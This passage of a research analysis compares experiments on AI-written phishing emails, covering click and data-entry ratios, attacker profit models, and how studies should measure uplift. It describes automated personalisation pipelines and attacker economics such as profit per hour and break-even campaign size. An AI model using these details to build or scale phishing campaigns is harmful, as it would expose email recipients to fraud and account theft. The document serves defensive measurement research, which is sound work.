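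Better AI may explain only part of this change. Both click rates were 54% in the second experiment because the rate for AI-written emails had risen and the rate for human-written emails had fallen. If the human-written emails had done as well as in the first experiment, the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate would have been about 0.7 to 0.8. The control rate fell too, which suggests that the second group of volunteers may have been more cautious in general.

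Heiding and colleagues also rated how much editing the AI emails needed. They would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% in 2023. This suggests real progress, but the researchers were rating their own tool's emails, and the ones they would have left unchanged may not convince recipients.

### Microsoft's figure of 54% against 12%

In 2025 Microsoft claimed that AI-automated phishing emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for standard ones. Both figures match the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, whose results were public before the journal version appeared in 2026. The claim therefore seems to be based on 14 clicks among 26 university volunteers and 3 among another 26, not on Microsoft's records of attacks against its customers.

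Microsoft's figures imply that AI makes phishing 4.5 times as effective. The exact counts give a ratio of 4.7, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 14. Both ratios are for personalised AI emails relative to an adapted spam message. In the same experiment, the ratio between the AI emails and the human expert's was 1.0.

### Clicks by university staff

Czybik and colleagues sent far more emails, to 7,741 addresses at TU Braunschweig. To write the personalised ones, they ran several small models on their own computers. Llama 3.2 extracted facts from up to five web pages about each person, DeepSeek-R1 turned these into a profile, and Phi-4 chose a fictitious sender and wrote the email. The researchers had trained this version of Phi-4 on invented examples from GPT-4o.

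The researchers compared these emails with three alternatives. A senior researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing per email. Most of the remaining employees received one of two generic emails: a password notice that the researchers adapted from earlier training, or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Per email sent | Per email delivered |
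|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's main comparison is between click rates of 10.0% for personalised AI emails and 3.7% and 4.1% for generic ones. The researchers say all three are shares of emails delivered, but the 10.0% is a share of emails sent. When the rates use the same base, personalised AI emails got 2.6 times as many clicks as generic ones per email delivered, or 3.0 times as many per email sent.

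Other ratios from the same experiment have also been published. The paper gives an increase of 2.74, which matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including the human-written ones, divided by the rate for all generic emails. In the abstract for the August 2026 conference, Czybik and colleagues write that AI-based spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press page from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives both "three times as effective" and a factor of 2.4. The factor of 2.4 matches a comparison with the human-written generic email alone.

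A more serious problem with all these ratios is that the two kinds of email went to different kinds of people. The researchers could personalise emails only for employees with public information online. The 3,731 employees without any such information made up 86% of those who received generic emails, and they clicked on 3.6% of the emails delivered to them. Some may have rarely used their accounts.

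The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of 600 people who did have public information. These people clicked on 32 of the 547 emails delivered, or 5.9%. Recipients clicked on personalised AI emails about 1.8 times as often, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.5.

The amount of public information about a person mattered in an unexpected way. Czybik and colleagues divided people into three groups by the length of their AI-written profiles.

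| Profile | Click rate, personalised AI | Click rate, generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

Among people with long profiles, the personalised emails barely outperformed the generic ones, although each generic rate is based on only 10 or 12 clicks. Czybik and colleagues think the model used long profiles badly, paraphrasing and straying from the subject instead of repeating specific details. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence receive many invitations from strangers and have learned to ignore them.

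The experiment also compared personalised emails written by AI with personalised emails written by a human. The human author used the same kind of information and the same fictitious senders as the AI, and the researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from those with public information. The AI emails got 0.43 times as many clicks as the human's, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.62. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it reflects the skill of one senior researcher in phishing and security, and another author might have done worse.

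The two generic emails performed more alike. The AI-written one got 0.91 times as many clicks as the human-written one per email delivered and 0.82 times as many per email sent, and neither ratio is clearly different from 1. The ratio per email sent is probably safer, because the researchers randomly split employees without public information between the two emails, but 88% of the human-written emails arrived and 79% of the AI-written ones did. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, and the spam filter should have let both emails through, so something about the emails or how they were sent probably affected delivery. The emails also had different subjects, so any difference in clicks may be due to the subject rather than the author.

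Weinz and colleagues (2025) ran an even larger study, with 36,699 participants. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, AI-written emails had click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and outperformed traditional phishing in some cases. A rate above 30% is not evidence of AI uplift without the rate for human-written emails in the same companies.

### From clicks to submitted data

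Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the organisation, often one that the attacker has already taken over. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the security team of a large public university, which sent simulated phishing to 9,129 employees. The team recorded who opened the email and clicked, and also who entered data on the landing page, but did not store what people typed.

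GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. In one, a supervisor asked for information about professional development, another invited staff to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse, and the third offered a remote job. The percentages in the table are shares of recipients, except those in the last column.

| Email | Author | Opened | Clicked | Entered data | Entered data, per click |
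|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 49% |
| Supervisor | GPT-4 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% | 52% |
| Eclipse | Human | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Eclipse | GPT-4 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Job offer | Human | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 19% |
| All three | Human | 50.7% | 10.9% | 4.8% | 44% |
| All three | GPT-4 | 49.8% | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |

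Dividing GPT-4's rate by the human's at each step gives the following ratios:

| Email | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Eclipse | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| Job offer | 0.87 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

Across the three emails together, about 44% of people who clicked went on to enter data, whether GPT-4 or a human had written the email, so clicks alone would have given nearly the same estimate of AI uplift as data entry. The job offer was an exception, as GPT-4's version got slightly more clicks but fewer entries. But only 14 people entered data after GPT-4's job offer and 18 after the human's, so the true AI-to-human ratio for data entry could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6.

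A similar contrast appears among employees who managed other people. Among the 490 managers who received the supervisor email, the click rate was 19% for both versions, but 8.3% entered data after GPT-4's email and 4.8% after the human's, a ratio of 1.7. These data-entry rates represent only 20 and 12 people, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance in one of many subgroups.

GPT-4 clearly outperformed the human only with the eclipse email, where the differences in opens, clicks and data entry were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They also mark the overall difference in clicks as significant, but its *t*-value of 1.84 corresponds to a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.07 even before the correction, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

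The eclipse result may reflect the two particular emails more than a general difference between AI and human authors. Thousands of people took part, but each author wrote only one email on each subject. A better subject line or a clearer request in GPT-4's version could have caused the whole difference, and the human might have written the better email on another day. Sending the same two emails to more people would measure the difference between them more precisely, but it wouldn't show how often AI writes the better one.

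The researchers also edited the human's emails slightly to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. This helps isolate the effect of the wording, but it removes other choices that a human attacker might make better or worse than an AI. The edits probably moved the ratio closer to 1.

The subject and apparent sender affected data entry much more than the author did. Among the human-written emails, the supervisor's request led to data entry nine times as often as the job offer, whereas changing the author never changed the rate by more than a factor of 1.7. In a questionnaire, people who had entered data rated their agreement with several explanations from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 4.77 that the internal address had influenced their trust and 3.43 for the urgency of the email. Only 34 of the 463 people answered, so the averages are rough, but they fit the experimental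 results. Better writing may do little to increase data entry when an email appears to come from the recipient's own supervisor.

In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Brachten (2025) used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to personalise simulated phishing emails at a professional services company. He measured both clicks and conversions, in which recipients completed the action requested in the email. The personalised AI emails produced significantly more clicks and conversions than generic ones.

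Brachten compared his AI emails with generic ones from past campaigns instead of sending both kinds at the same time. Any increase could therefore have come from staff becoming less careful, or from the earlier lures being dull, rather than from AI. This problem affects his comparisons among the AI emails less. Emails personalised to the organisation produced more conversions than emails personalised to the individual. He thinks this may be because too much personal detail makes people suspicious. In Braunschweig, personalisation to the individual also worked less well on the people the AI had the most information about.

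### Comparing the ratios

The studies' ratios for AI uplift range from 0.43 to 4.7. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from combining the effect of AI authorship with the effect of personalisation.

| Study | AI-written email | Compared with | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised | Adapted spam | Clicks | 4.7 (1.5–14) |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised | One expert email for everyone | Clicks | 1.0 (0.6–1.7) |
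| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised | Generic emails to similar people | Clicks | 1.8 (1.2–2.5) |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised | Personalised human emails | Clicks | 0.43 (0.30–0.62) |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | Generic human email | Clicks | 0.91 (0.66–1.25) |
| Bethany and colleagues | Shared template | Human template on the same subject | Clicks | 1.11 (0.99–1.25) |
| Bethany and colleagues | Shared template | Human template on the same subject | Data entry | 1.13 (0.94–1.35) |

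When humans and AI had the same task, AI did about as well with generic emails and worse with personalised ones. It did much better only when its emails were more personalised than those it was compared with. The intervals in the table account for the number of recipients but not for the small number of texts, so they understate the uncertainty about AI and human authors in general.

Comparisons with generic email are still useful, because the right comparison depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done. Someone who wants to reach 3,000 people would probably not spend seven minutes on each, which would take about 350 hours. Without AI, this attacker would send a generic email, so the relevant ratio is 1.8. An attacker interested in a few senior officials could write to each personally, and for that attacker the Braunschweig emails would have been worse than personally written ones.

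The ratios also leave out the attacker's time. The human author in Braunschweig spent nearly 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or about 2 clicks per hour. The AI system needed about 45 seconds of computing per email and almost no human labour once the researchers had built it. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, preparing an email took about 34 minutes by hand and less than 3 minutes using AI with human checks. AI can therefore help an attacker greatly even when it gets fewer clicks per email.

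The models that wrote the emails or researched the recipients in these experiments all date from January 2025 or earlier and are much less capable than those of late 2026. The systems in Braunschweig were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

Newer models may write more effective emails, but the evidence is mixed. Bethany and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which human-written emails deceived more people than those by GPT-3, a much older model. Together with the two experiments by Heiding's group, this suggests that AI improved relative to human authors. But Brachten found no significant difference between GPT-4o and its smaller version. A better model may add little when a simple email already contains the relevant details or the recipient already trusts the sender. There was more room for improvement in Braunschweig, where matching the human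 author would have more than doubled clicks on the personalised AI emails.

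## How does stopping at clicks distort the estimate of AI uplift?

Most experiments with AI-written phishing stop at the click, so they measure uplift only in getting people to the landing page. The same uplift applies to stolen accounts and money if a click on an AI-written email is as likely to end in a gain for the attacker as a click on a human-written one. Otherwise the click ratio may overstate or understate the uplift in those outcomes, and the less effective author may even have the higher click rate.

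### Click uplift and true uplift

Suppose that a share *p*₀ of the people who receive a human-written lure click on it, and that each click ends in a gain for the attacker with probability *q*₀. The attacker then succeeds with a share *p*₀ × *q*₀ of the messages. If *p*₁ and *q*₁ are the same quantities for AI-written lures, then:

true uplift = (*p*₁ × *q*₁) / (*p*₀ × *q*₀) = (*p*₁ / *p*₀) × (*q*₁ / *q*₀)

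A click study measures how much AI changes the click rate (*p*₁/*p*₀) but not how much it changes the share of clicks that lead to harm (*q*₁/*q*₀), so its estimate of uplift is right only if that share is the same in both arms. Researchers can estimate uplift without knowing the share itself, but they need to know whether AI changes it.

In the invented example below, researchers send 10,000 messages in each arm. People click on 5% of the human-written lures and 10% of the AI-written ones, so the ratio of AI to human clicks is 2 in every row. One in ten clicks on a human-written lure ends in compromise.

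| Effect of AI on *q* | *q*, human-written | *q*, AI-written | Compromises, human-written | Compromises, AI-written | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Lower | 10% | 6% | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Higher | 10% | 15% | 50 | 150 | 3.0 |

*q* could be lower with AI if a more interesting email attracts people who are just curious. In the second row, the 500 people who would have clicked anyway still convert at 10%, but the 500 extra clickers convert at 2%, so AI adds 10 compromises instead of 50.

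A mismatch between the email and the landing page could weaken the attack more, because it affects everyone who clicks. Someone who clicks a link about their own research and lands on an ordinary login form may become suspicious, even if a plain password notice would have fooled them. If this reduced *q* to 4%, the AI-written lures would lead to 40 compromises, fewer than the human-written ones, despite getting twice as many clicks.

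Brachten found that emails personalised to the individual produced fewer completed actions than emails personalised to the organisation. If both kinds drew similar numbers of clicks, the individually personalised emails had a lower *q*, the share of clicks that led to a completed action.

*q* could also be higher with AI, because a convincing email may make people less likely to check the page. In the Indiana experiment, students who thought a friend had emailed them entered their passwords on a page outside the university's domain. An AI-written email that mentions a real colleague or project might have a similar effect. If it drew no more clicks than a human-written email but doubled *q*, a click study would find no uplift even though AI had doubled the number of compromises.

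The only direct comparison of what people do after clicking covers one further step, entering data. In the university experiment that compared GPT-4 with a communications professional, about 44% of people who clicked entered data, whether GPT-4 or the professional had written the email. Across the three email subjects, GPT-4's rate of entries per click ranged from 0.7 to 1.1 times the professional's, and the lowest figure came from only a few dozen entries. But the researchers had matched the emails in subject, sender and urgency, which left few reasons for *q* to differ. It could differ more between a personalised email and a generic one.

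The result can still show how much *q* would have to change to cancel the measured uplift. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, personalised AI emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones among university staff with public information online. To cancel that advantage, *q* would have to be about 44% lower for the personalised emails than for the generic ones.

### Differences shrink even when *q* is equal

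An equal *q* leaves the ratio unchanged but reduces the difference between the arms. If both arms have the same *q*, then:

difference in compromises per message = *q* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

In the first row of the table, AI adds 500 clicks per 10,000 messages but only 50 compromises. Counting the extra clicks as extra victims would overstate the added harm by a factor of 10. With a *q* of 2.35%, it would overstate it by a factor of about 43.

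In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, for example, the click rate was 54% for personalised AI emails and 12% in the comparison arm, a difference of 42 clicks per hundred emails. If 2.35% of clicks in both arms made money for the attacker, the AI emails would produce about one extra paying victim per hundred emails.

### A profit model with borrowed conversion rates

Heiding and colleagues needed a value for *q* to estimate how much attackers could earn. They write that the literature lacks credible estimates of *q*, which is why other studies stop at click rates. They could not estimate it from their own experiment because its links led to a survey.

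An earlier calculation in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* treated the 66% click rate from the group's phishing experiment as the success rate of an attack, which in effect assumes that every click makes money. If *q*, the share of clicks that make money, were 2.35%, the success rate would be about 1.6%.

For the newer model, the researchers took conversion rates from marketing, where a conversion rate is the share of website visitors who do what the seller wants, such as placing an order. They used the median rate of 2.35%, a low rate of 0.6% from real estate and a high rate of 7.9% from food and beverages.

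These values are not obviously unrealistic, since the 7.42% fraud rate that Oest and colleagues found among identified visitors to phishing pages falls within their range. But phishing victims differ from ordinary shoppers, and Heiding and colleagues note that the true rate could be higher, because people who fall for the email may be easier to exploit afterwards, or lower, because some will recognise the deception after clicking.

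The model multiplies the expected revenue from each email by the number of emails an attacker can prepare in an hour, then subtracts costs:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (payoff × *p* × *q* − cost per email) − hourly wage

The payoff of $136 per successful attack is an industry estimate. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job, so a positive result means that phishing pays better. The email cost has the wrong sign in the paper's cost formula, but the paper's results match the version above.

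A fully automated system takes one minute per email in the model, at a cost of $0.05. With the measured click rate of 53.8%, the middle value of *q* and the average US wage of $34.55, the profit per hour is:

60 × ($136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 − $0.05) − $34.55 ≈ $66

The human expert takes 30 minutes per email, at a cost of $0.01, and the emails have a click rate of 54.2%. The table gives the paper's results at the US wage and at an estimated global average wage of $2.25.

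| *q* | Expert, US wage | AI, US wage | Expert, global wage | AI, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$1.4 | $21.1 |
| 2.35% | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $1.2 | $98.0 |
| 7.9% | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $9.4 | $341.9 |

At the US wage, AI phishing loses money with the lowest *q* and earns more than $300 an hour with the highest. It breaks even at a *q* of about 0.86%. The small number of participants also makes the results uncertain, but much less than *q* does. The $66 figure has a standard error of about $19, whereas moving from the lowest to the highest *q* changes the profit by about $320.

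AI still does better at the lowest *q* than the expert does at the highest, whichever wage applies. Before wages, AI earns about $23 an hour at a *q* of 0.6%, while the expert earns about $12 at 7.9%. The expert's *q* is 13 times as high, but AI sends 30 times as many emails.

This makes the ranking more robust than the researchers' own sensitivity test shows. They changed *q* for all the arms together, so they did not test the case where AI emails convert less well than human ones. Comparing across the rows tests that case and shows that, with the expert at 7.9%, *q* for AI could fall to about 0.33% before the expert earned more.

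The size of AI's advantage is much less certain. Heiding and colleagues report that AI increases profitability by up to 50 times, but a ratio of profits can change greatly with *q*. At the global wage, AI earns about 36 times as much per hour as the expert when *q* is 7.9%, and about 80 times as much when *q* is 2.35%, because the expert then barely breaks even. At 0.6% the expert loses money, so the ratio is no longer meaningful.

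### How the model counts time

AI's advantage in the model comes almost entirely from saved time, since its click rate is the same as the expert's. The model uses 30 minutes of expert time per email, but in the experiment all 24 people in the expert group received the same text. The model therefore combines the click rate of a shared email with roughly the time needed to research and write an individual one.

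If the expert spent 30 minutes on the shared text and sent it to 24 people, that would be 1.25 minutes per recipient. At the US wage and a *q* of 2.35%, the expert would then earn about $48 an hour, not far below the $66 for AI. AI at the lowest *q* would no longer earn more than the expert at the highest *q*.

This correction applies to a small group with similar interests. For a larger, more varied audience, the expert would have to write several versions or accept fewer clicks. The 30-minute figure is reasonable for an attacker who researches each person, but that attacker might get a different click rate.

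The model also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which the researchers acknowledge probably makes phishing look too profitable. The omission especially favours AI, because sending emails faster produces more clicks to follow up. An hour of emailing produces about 32 clicks for AI and one for the expert. If each click takes five minutes to follow up, AI's hour of emailing creates another 2.7 hours of work. At the US wage and the middle *q*, its result then falls from a profit of $66 an hour to a loss of about $7.

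Follow-up takes less of the attacker's time if software collects the passwords and the attacker deals only with successful cases. Bursztein and colleagues found that hijackers spent roughly 20 minutes on an account worth exploiting. Adding 20 minutes per success reduces the profit from $66 to about $45 an hour. The omitted time probably matters less for password theft than for a scam based on conversation, where it could determine whether the scam is profitable.

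The same issue affects the comparison between fully automated emails and those that a person checks. Checking raises the time per email to 4 minutes 24 seconds and cuts the profit, at the US wage and middle *q*, from about $66 to $7 an hour. It barely changed the click rate, so in the model it is mostly wasted effort. It could still be worthwhile if it prevented mistakes that people notice after clicking, but *q* would have to rise about fourfold, to 9.7%, to match the profit of full automation.

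### Where *q* changes the decision

Someone deciding whether to build an AI phishing system has to consider its development cost as well as its hourly profit. Heiding and colleagues estimate that development takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. At the global wage, the attacker would recover this after targeting 2,832 people if *q* is 7.9%, 9,878 if it is 2.35%, and 45,860 if it is 0.6%. The number of targets needed therefore ranges from the size of a medium-sized organisation to the population of a town.

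The choice between AI and an expert depends much less on *q*. The paper says AI becomes more profitable for groups of around 5,000 people at any of the three values of *q*, but the figures in its profit table put the crossover at about 15,000 to 16,000 people at the global wage. The crossover hardly changes with *q* because AI and expert emails have almost the same click rate, so they bring in almost the same revenue when *q* is the same for both. AI therefore has to recover its development cost through saved time, which is worth only about a dollar per email at the global wage.

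Defenders face a similar uncertainty. The researchers calculated what share of incoming email would have to be phishing to justify paying for an AI model to screen every message, assuming that an attacker's gain equals the victim's loss. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share is 2.56% if *q* is 0.6% and 0.19% if *q* is 7.9%. They put the actual share at about 1%, so screening with this model is worthwhile at the high value of *q* but not at the low one, and measuring click rates more precisely would not show which value is right.

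### AI help after the click

The distortion can be greater when AI also helps with the rest of the attack. In most email experiments, AI only writes the message. Both arms lead to the same harmless page, which makes the comparison of emails fair but excludes any uplift from a more convincing website. Heiding and colleagues cite earlier work that tested whether chatbots could generate phishing sites as well as messages. An attacker who used AI for both might have a higher *q* than one who used it only for the email.

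A study by Gressel and colleagues shows how counting only first responses could miss an effect of AI. Every participant had agreed to exchange messages for a week with two partners, one an AI and one a human, and believed both were human. A count of initial contacts would therefore have shown no difference, but by the end of the week more than twice as many participants had installed an app at the AI's request as at the human's.

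Other measurements from the same experiment suggest why. Participants gave the AI higher scores for overall trust (*p* = 0.007) and typically sent it 70–80% of their messages. Several described it as an attentive listener. These differences could develop only over several exchanges. They do not show that trust caused the installations, especially since the two partners recommended different apps.

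AI may also let one scammer handle more conversations. Some insiders told Gressel and colleagues about small trials in which one operator used a language model to answer several victims at once. If this became routine, it would reduce the time spent on follow-up, which the profit model leaves out. According to Herley's analysis, spending less time on each conversation makes it profitable to pursue people who are less likely to pay.

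The amount stolen can change too. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the average gains from a successful human-written and AI-written attack, then:

uplift in money = (*p*₁ / *p*₀) × (*q*₁ / *q*₀) × (*m*₁ / *m*₀)

Heiding and colleagues use a payoff of $136 in every arm, although they suggest payoffs could range from about $10 for a low-value password to more than $10,000 for targeted corporate fraud. They also assume that the chance of success is independent of the amount gained. That may not hold for personalised phishing, because the information that makes an email convincing can also identify people with more money or access. A shift towards richer victims would increase the total loss without changing clicks or *q*.

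### More attacks at lower cost

A click rate is a rate per message, so it leaves out how many messages an attacker sends. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, separate these effects. They define efficacy uplift as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift compares the number of attacks:

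volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts per attacker with AI) / (attackers without AI × attempts per attacker without AI)

A click ratio measures only part of efficacy uplift, because an attack can still fail after the click. Total uplift also depends on the damage per successful attack.

The two effects can point in opposite directions. In Braunschweig, a researcher spent nearly 12 hours writing to 100 people and got 24 clicks. The AI system wrote to 3,310 people and got 330. AI got only 0.42 times as many clicks per email sent, but it sent 33 times as many emails:

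campaign uplift = 33.1 × 0.42 × (*q*₁ / *q*₀) ≈ 14 × (*q*₁ / *q*₀)

If *q* were the same for both campaigns, the AI campaign would produce about 14 times as many compromises as the human one. It would still produce more unless its *q* was less than about a fourteenth of the human campaign's. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at about $0.03 per email, so money would hardly limit the number of messages.

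The factor of 14 applies only if the attacker would otherwise have written to 100 people individually. If the attacker would otherwise have sent a generic email to all 3,310, AI would not increase the number of emails, and with an equal *q* the uplift would be only the click ratio of about 1.8.

A price per message can also leave out the work and risk of sending more emails. Heiding and colleagues assume that spam filters flag a new domain after about 100 emails, so a large campaign needs a steady supply of domains. These cost only about a dollar each, but buying and managing them takes work. A larger campaign is also more likely to reach someone who reports it.

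Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI systems of late 2025 gave the largest overall uplift in a phishing scenario, which also had one of the largest increases in volume. The results are better evidence of which effects to consider than of how large those effects are. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for this scenario, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In a ransomware scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

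The benefit of using AI at one step of an attack can appear at a different step. In their model of a scenario that begins with phishing, for example, they give research and preparation a 100% chance of success because the attack would not otherwise take place, so better preparation raises the chance of success at later steps. Similarly, an AI system that finds people whose accounts lack strong login protection might raise *q* without making anyone more likely to click.

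### Reports can change the comparison

Click rates in a simulation usually include everyone who clicked before the exercise ended. In a real attack, a report may lead the security team to remove the email before some of those people would have clicked. If AI changes how soon or how often people report, it also changes how many people have a chance to click.

According to TechRepublic, a technology news site, IBM's security researchers compared an AI-written phishing email with a human-written one at a company in 2023. The AI-written email had a click rate of 11%, compared with 14% for the human-written one, and employees reported it as suspicious more often. The click ratio of 0.79 may therefore overstate how well the AI-written email performed.

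If reports led the company to remove the AI-written email after half of its potential clicks and the human-written one after three quarters, the click rates would fall to 5.5% and 10.5% respectively, and the ratio to 0.52. If the AI-written email aroused less suspicion than the human-written one, as Francia and colleagues' survey suggests personalised AI-written emails may, accounting for removal would raise the ratio instead.

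### Are clicks good enough for ranking lures?

Researchers who only want to know which of several emails is most dangerous can compare clicks without estimating *q*, provided that the email with the most clicks does not lose its lead afterwards. An email with three times as many clicks as another stays ahead unless its *q* is less than a third of the other's. Random assignment, a shared landing page and lures on the same subject all make such a large gap in *q* less likely.

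The experiment with GPT-4 and the communications professional supports this defence. Its six emails rank almost the same by clicks as by data entry. Only the two supervisor emails swap places with each other, as do the two job offers, and the two emails in each pair had nearly equal click rates.

Clicks were a poor guide to the size of the gaps between emails. The human-written supervisor email got 4.8 times as many clicks as the human-written job offer but nearly nine times as many data entries. The close comparisons were between AI and human authors. For both the supervisor email and the job offer, the author who got more clicks got fewer data entries, although neither difference was large enough to be reliable. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, AI and the expert had almost identical click rates, so even a small difference in *q* would determine which was more harmful.

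The defence is weaker when lures lead to different pages, since Bursztein and colleagues found that submission rates varied fifteenfold among real phishing pages.

A ranking by clicks may also become less reliable if attackers or researchers use clicks to improve the lures. Heiding and colleagues designed their tool to record clicks and use the results to refine later emails. Selecting emails this way would favour any that attract clicks, including those that people click out of curiosity without going on to enter a password. The click rate could then keep rising while the number of stolen passwords stayed the same, and a study that stopped at clicks would record growing AI uplift.

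## What should a study measure when it cannot follow people to real harm?

A study of AI uplift can usually measure more than clicks, because researchers can record that someone submitted a password without seeing the password, and can count how many people report the message. These later outcomes are rarer than clicks, so measuring them takes many more participants. Some organisations allow researchers to measure only clicks, and the researchers then have to estimate or bound what would have happened next.

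### Design choices

To compare attackers who use AI with attackers who do not, researchers should recruit several people to write lures for each group, because with only one writer per group the result would depend heavily on each writer's skill. They should randomly decide which writers may use AI, give all the writers the same information and time limit, and randomly assign the recipients.

Every arm should lead to a form that records whether people submit data but doesn't store what they type. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, describe an exercise at NIST in which 5,024 employees received a fake warning about their security tokens. Of these, 439 (8.7%) clicked, but only 107 (24.4% of clickers, or 2.1% of recipients) entered data on the landing page. Counting clicks alone would have given about four times as many apparent victims. Steves and colleagues think the request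 for credentials made people suspicious. A form in every arm would show whether people who click are more likely to stop at that request after one kind of lure than another.

A study that uses the same landing page in every arm measures the effect of the emails alone, while one that matches the page to each email also measures any help AI gives with the page. Researchers can separate the two effects by assigning half of each email arm to a page made with AI and half to a page made without it. This requires no extra participants to estimate the average effect of the email or the page. Researchers would need about four times as many people to detect an extra effect of the same size from combining an AI-written email with an AI-made page.

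Researchers should reveal the simulation only after people submit the password form, or at the end of the study for those who never submit it. In *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), employees received one of three emails that differed only in whether the link appeared as a web address, a button or linked words. This made the click rates easy to compare, but the landing page immediately explained the simulation, so the study could not show which version would have obtained the most passwords.

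Revealing the test when someone clicks also complicates any study that sends each person several lures, because only those who clicked get the training. The design of the training page can also affect how they respond to later lures. In Hydari and colleagues' data, pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report largely eliminated the rise in repeat clicking, while pages that pointed out the email's warning signs slightly increased it. Sending each person a single lure avoids the problem.

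Reporting should be the second main outcome, since a lure that nobody reports can keep collecting passwords. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that half of all reports at a financial technology firm arrived within 21 minutes, but the slowest tenth took more than 18.8 hours. A study should therefore collect reports for several days. They also found that the first report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the training employees had received. If the lure leads to a form, researchers could compare the first report with the first submission instead.

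A study should use the same base for all its rates and choose it before the study begins. The safest choice is everyone assigned to an arm, which for most studies is everyone who was sent a message. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) instead calculates clicks per opened email, because some participants never checked their inbox and could not have seen the security warning it tested. The click rate was 48.9% without the warning and 37.2% with it. That base is reasonable when the arms differ only in something people see after opening the email, but not when a study compares message writers, because their subject lines influence who opens the message.

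### The price in sample size

The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. If the two arms were equally effective, the study would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and if the difference were as large as expected, the study would detect it 80% of the time. For expected rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

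The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Heiding and colleagues measured rates of 12% for adapted spam and 54% for AI-written emails. With those rates, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.106 + 0.248) / 0.42², or about 16 people.

| Outcome | Rates to distinguish | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, spam and AI | 12% and 54% | 16 |
| Clicks, twice the rate of the NIST token email | 8.7% and 17.4% | About 230 |
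| Submissions, twice the rate of the NIST token email | 2.1% and 4.2% | About 1,080 |
| Submissions for a weaker lure | 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| Clicks, AI alone and AI with human help | 54% and 56% | About 9,700 |

The formula is only rough for very small samples, and a correction raises the 16 to about 20.

When AI doubles the rate of a rare outcome, the number of people needed per arm, *n*, is roughly 23.5 divided by the rate for human-written lures, so halving that rate doubles the sample. More persuasive lures reduce the sample needed. If they raised submission rates from 1% for human-written lures and 2% for AI-written ones to 10% and 20%, about 200 people per arm would be enough. The result would apply to strong lures, where AI may help less.

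Testing two main outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers can correct for this by testing submissions and reports at 2.5% significance each, which increases the sample by about a fifth, from 2,300 to 2,800 per arm in the fourth row.

The formula also assumes that people respond independently, but people who receive lures from the same author are exposed to the same strengths and mistakes. If each author writes to *m* people, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the responses of two people with the same author. If ρ is 0.01, the factor is 2 when each author writes to 101 people but only 1.1 when each writes to 11. Recruiting more authors can therefore greatly reduce the number of recipients a study needs.

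### Reporting a range when only clicks are allowed

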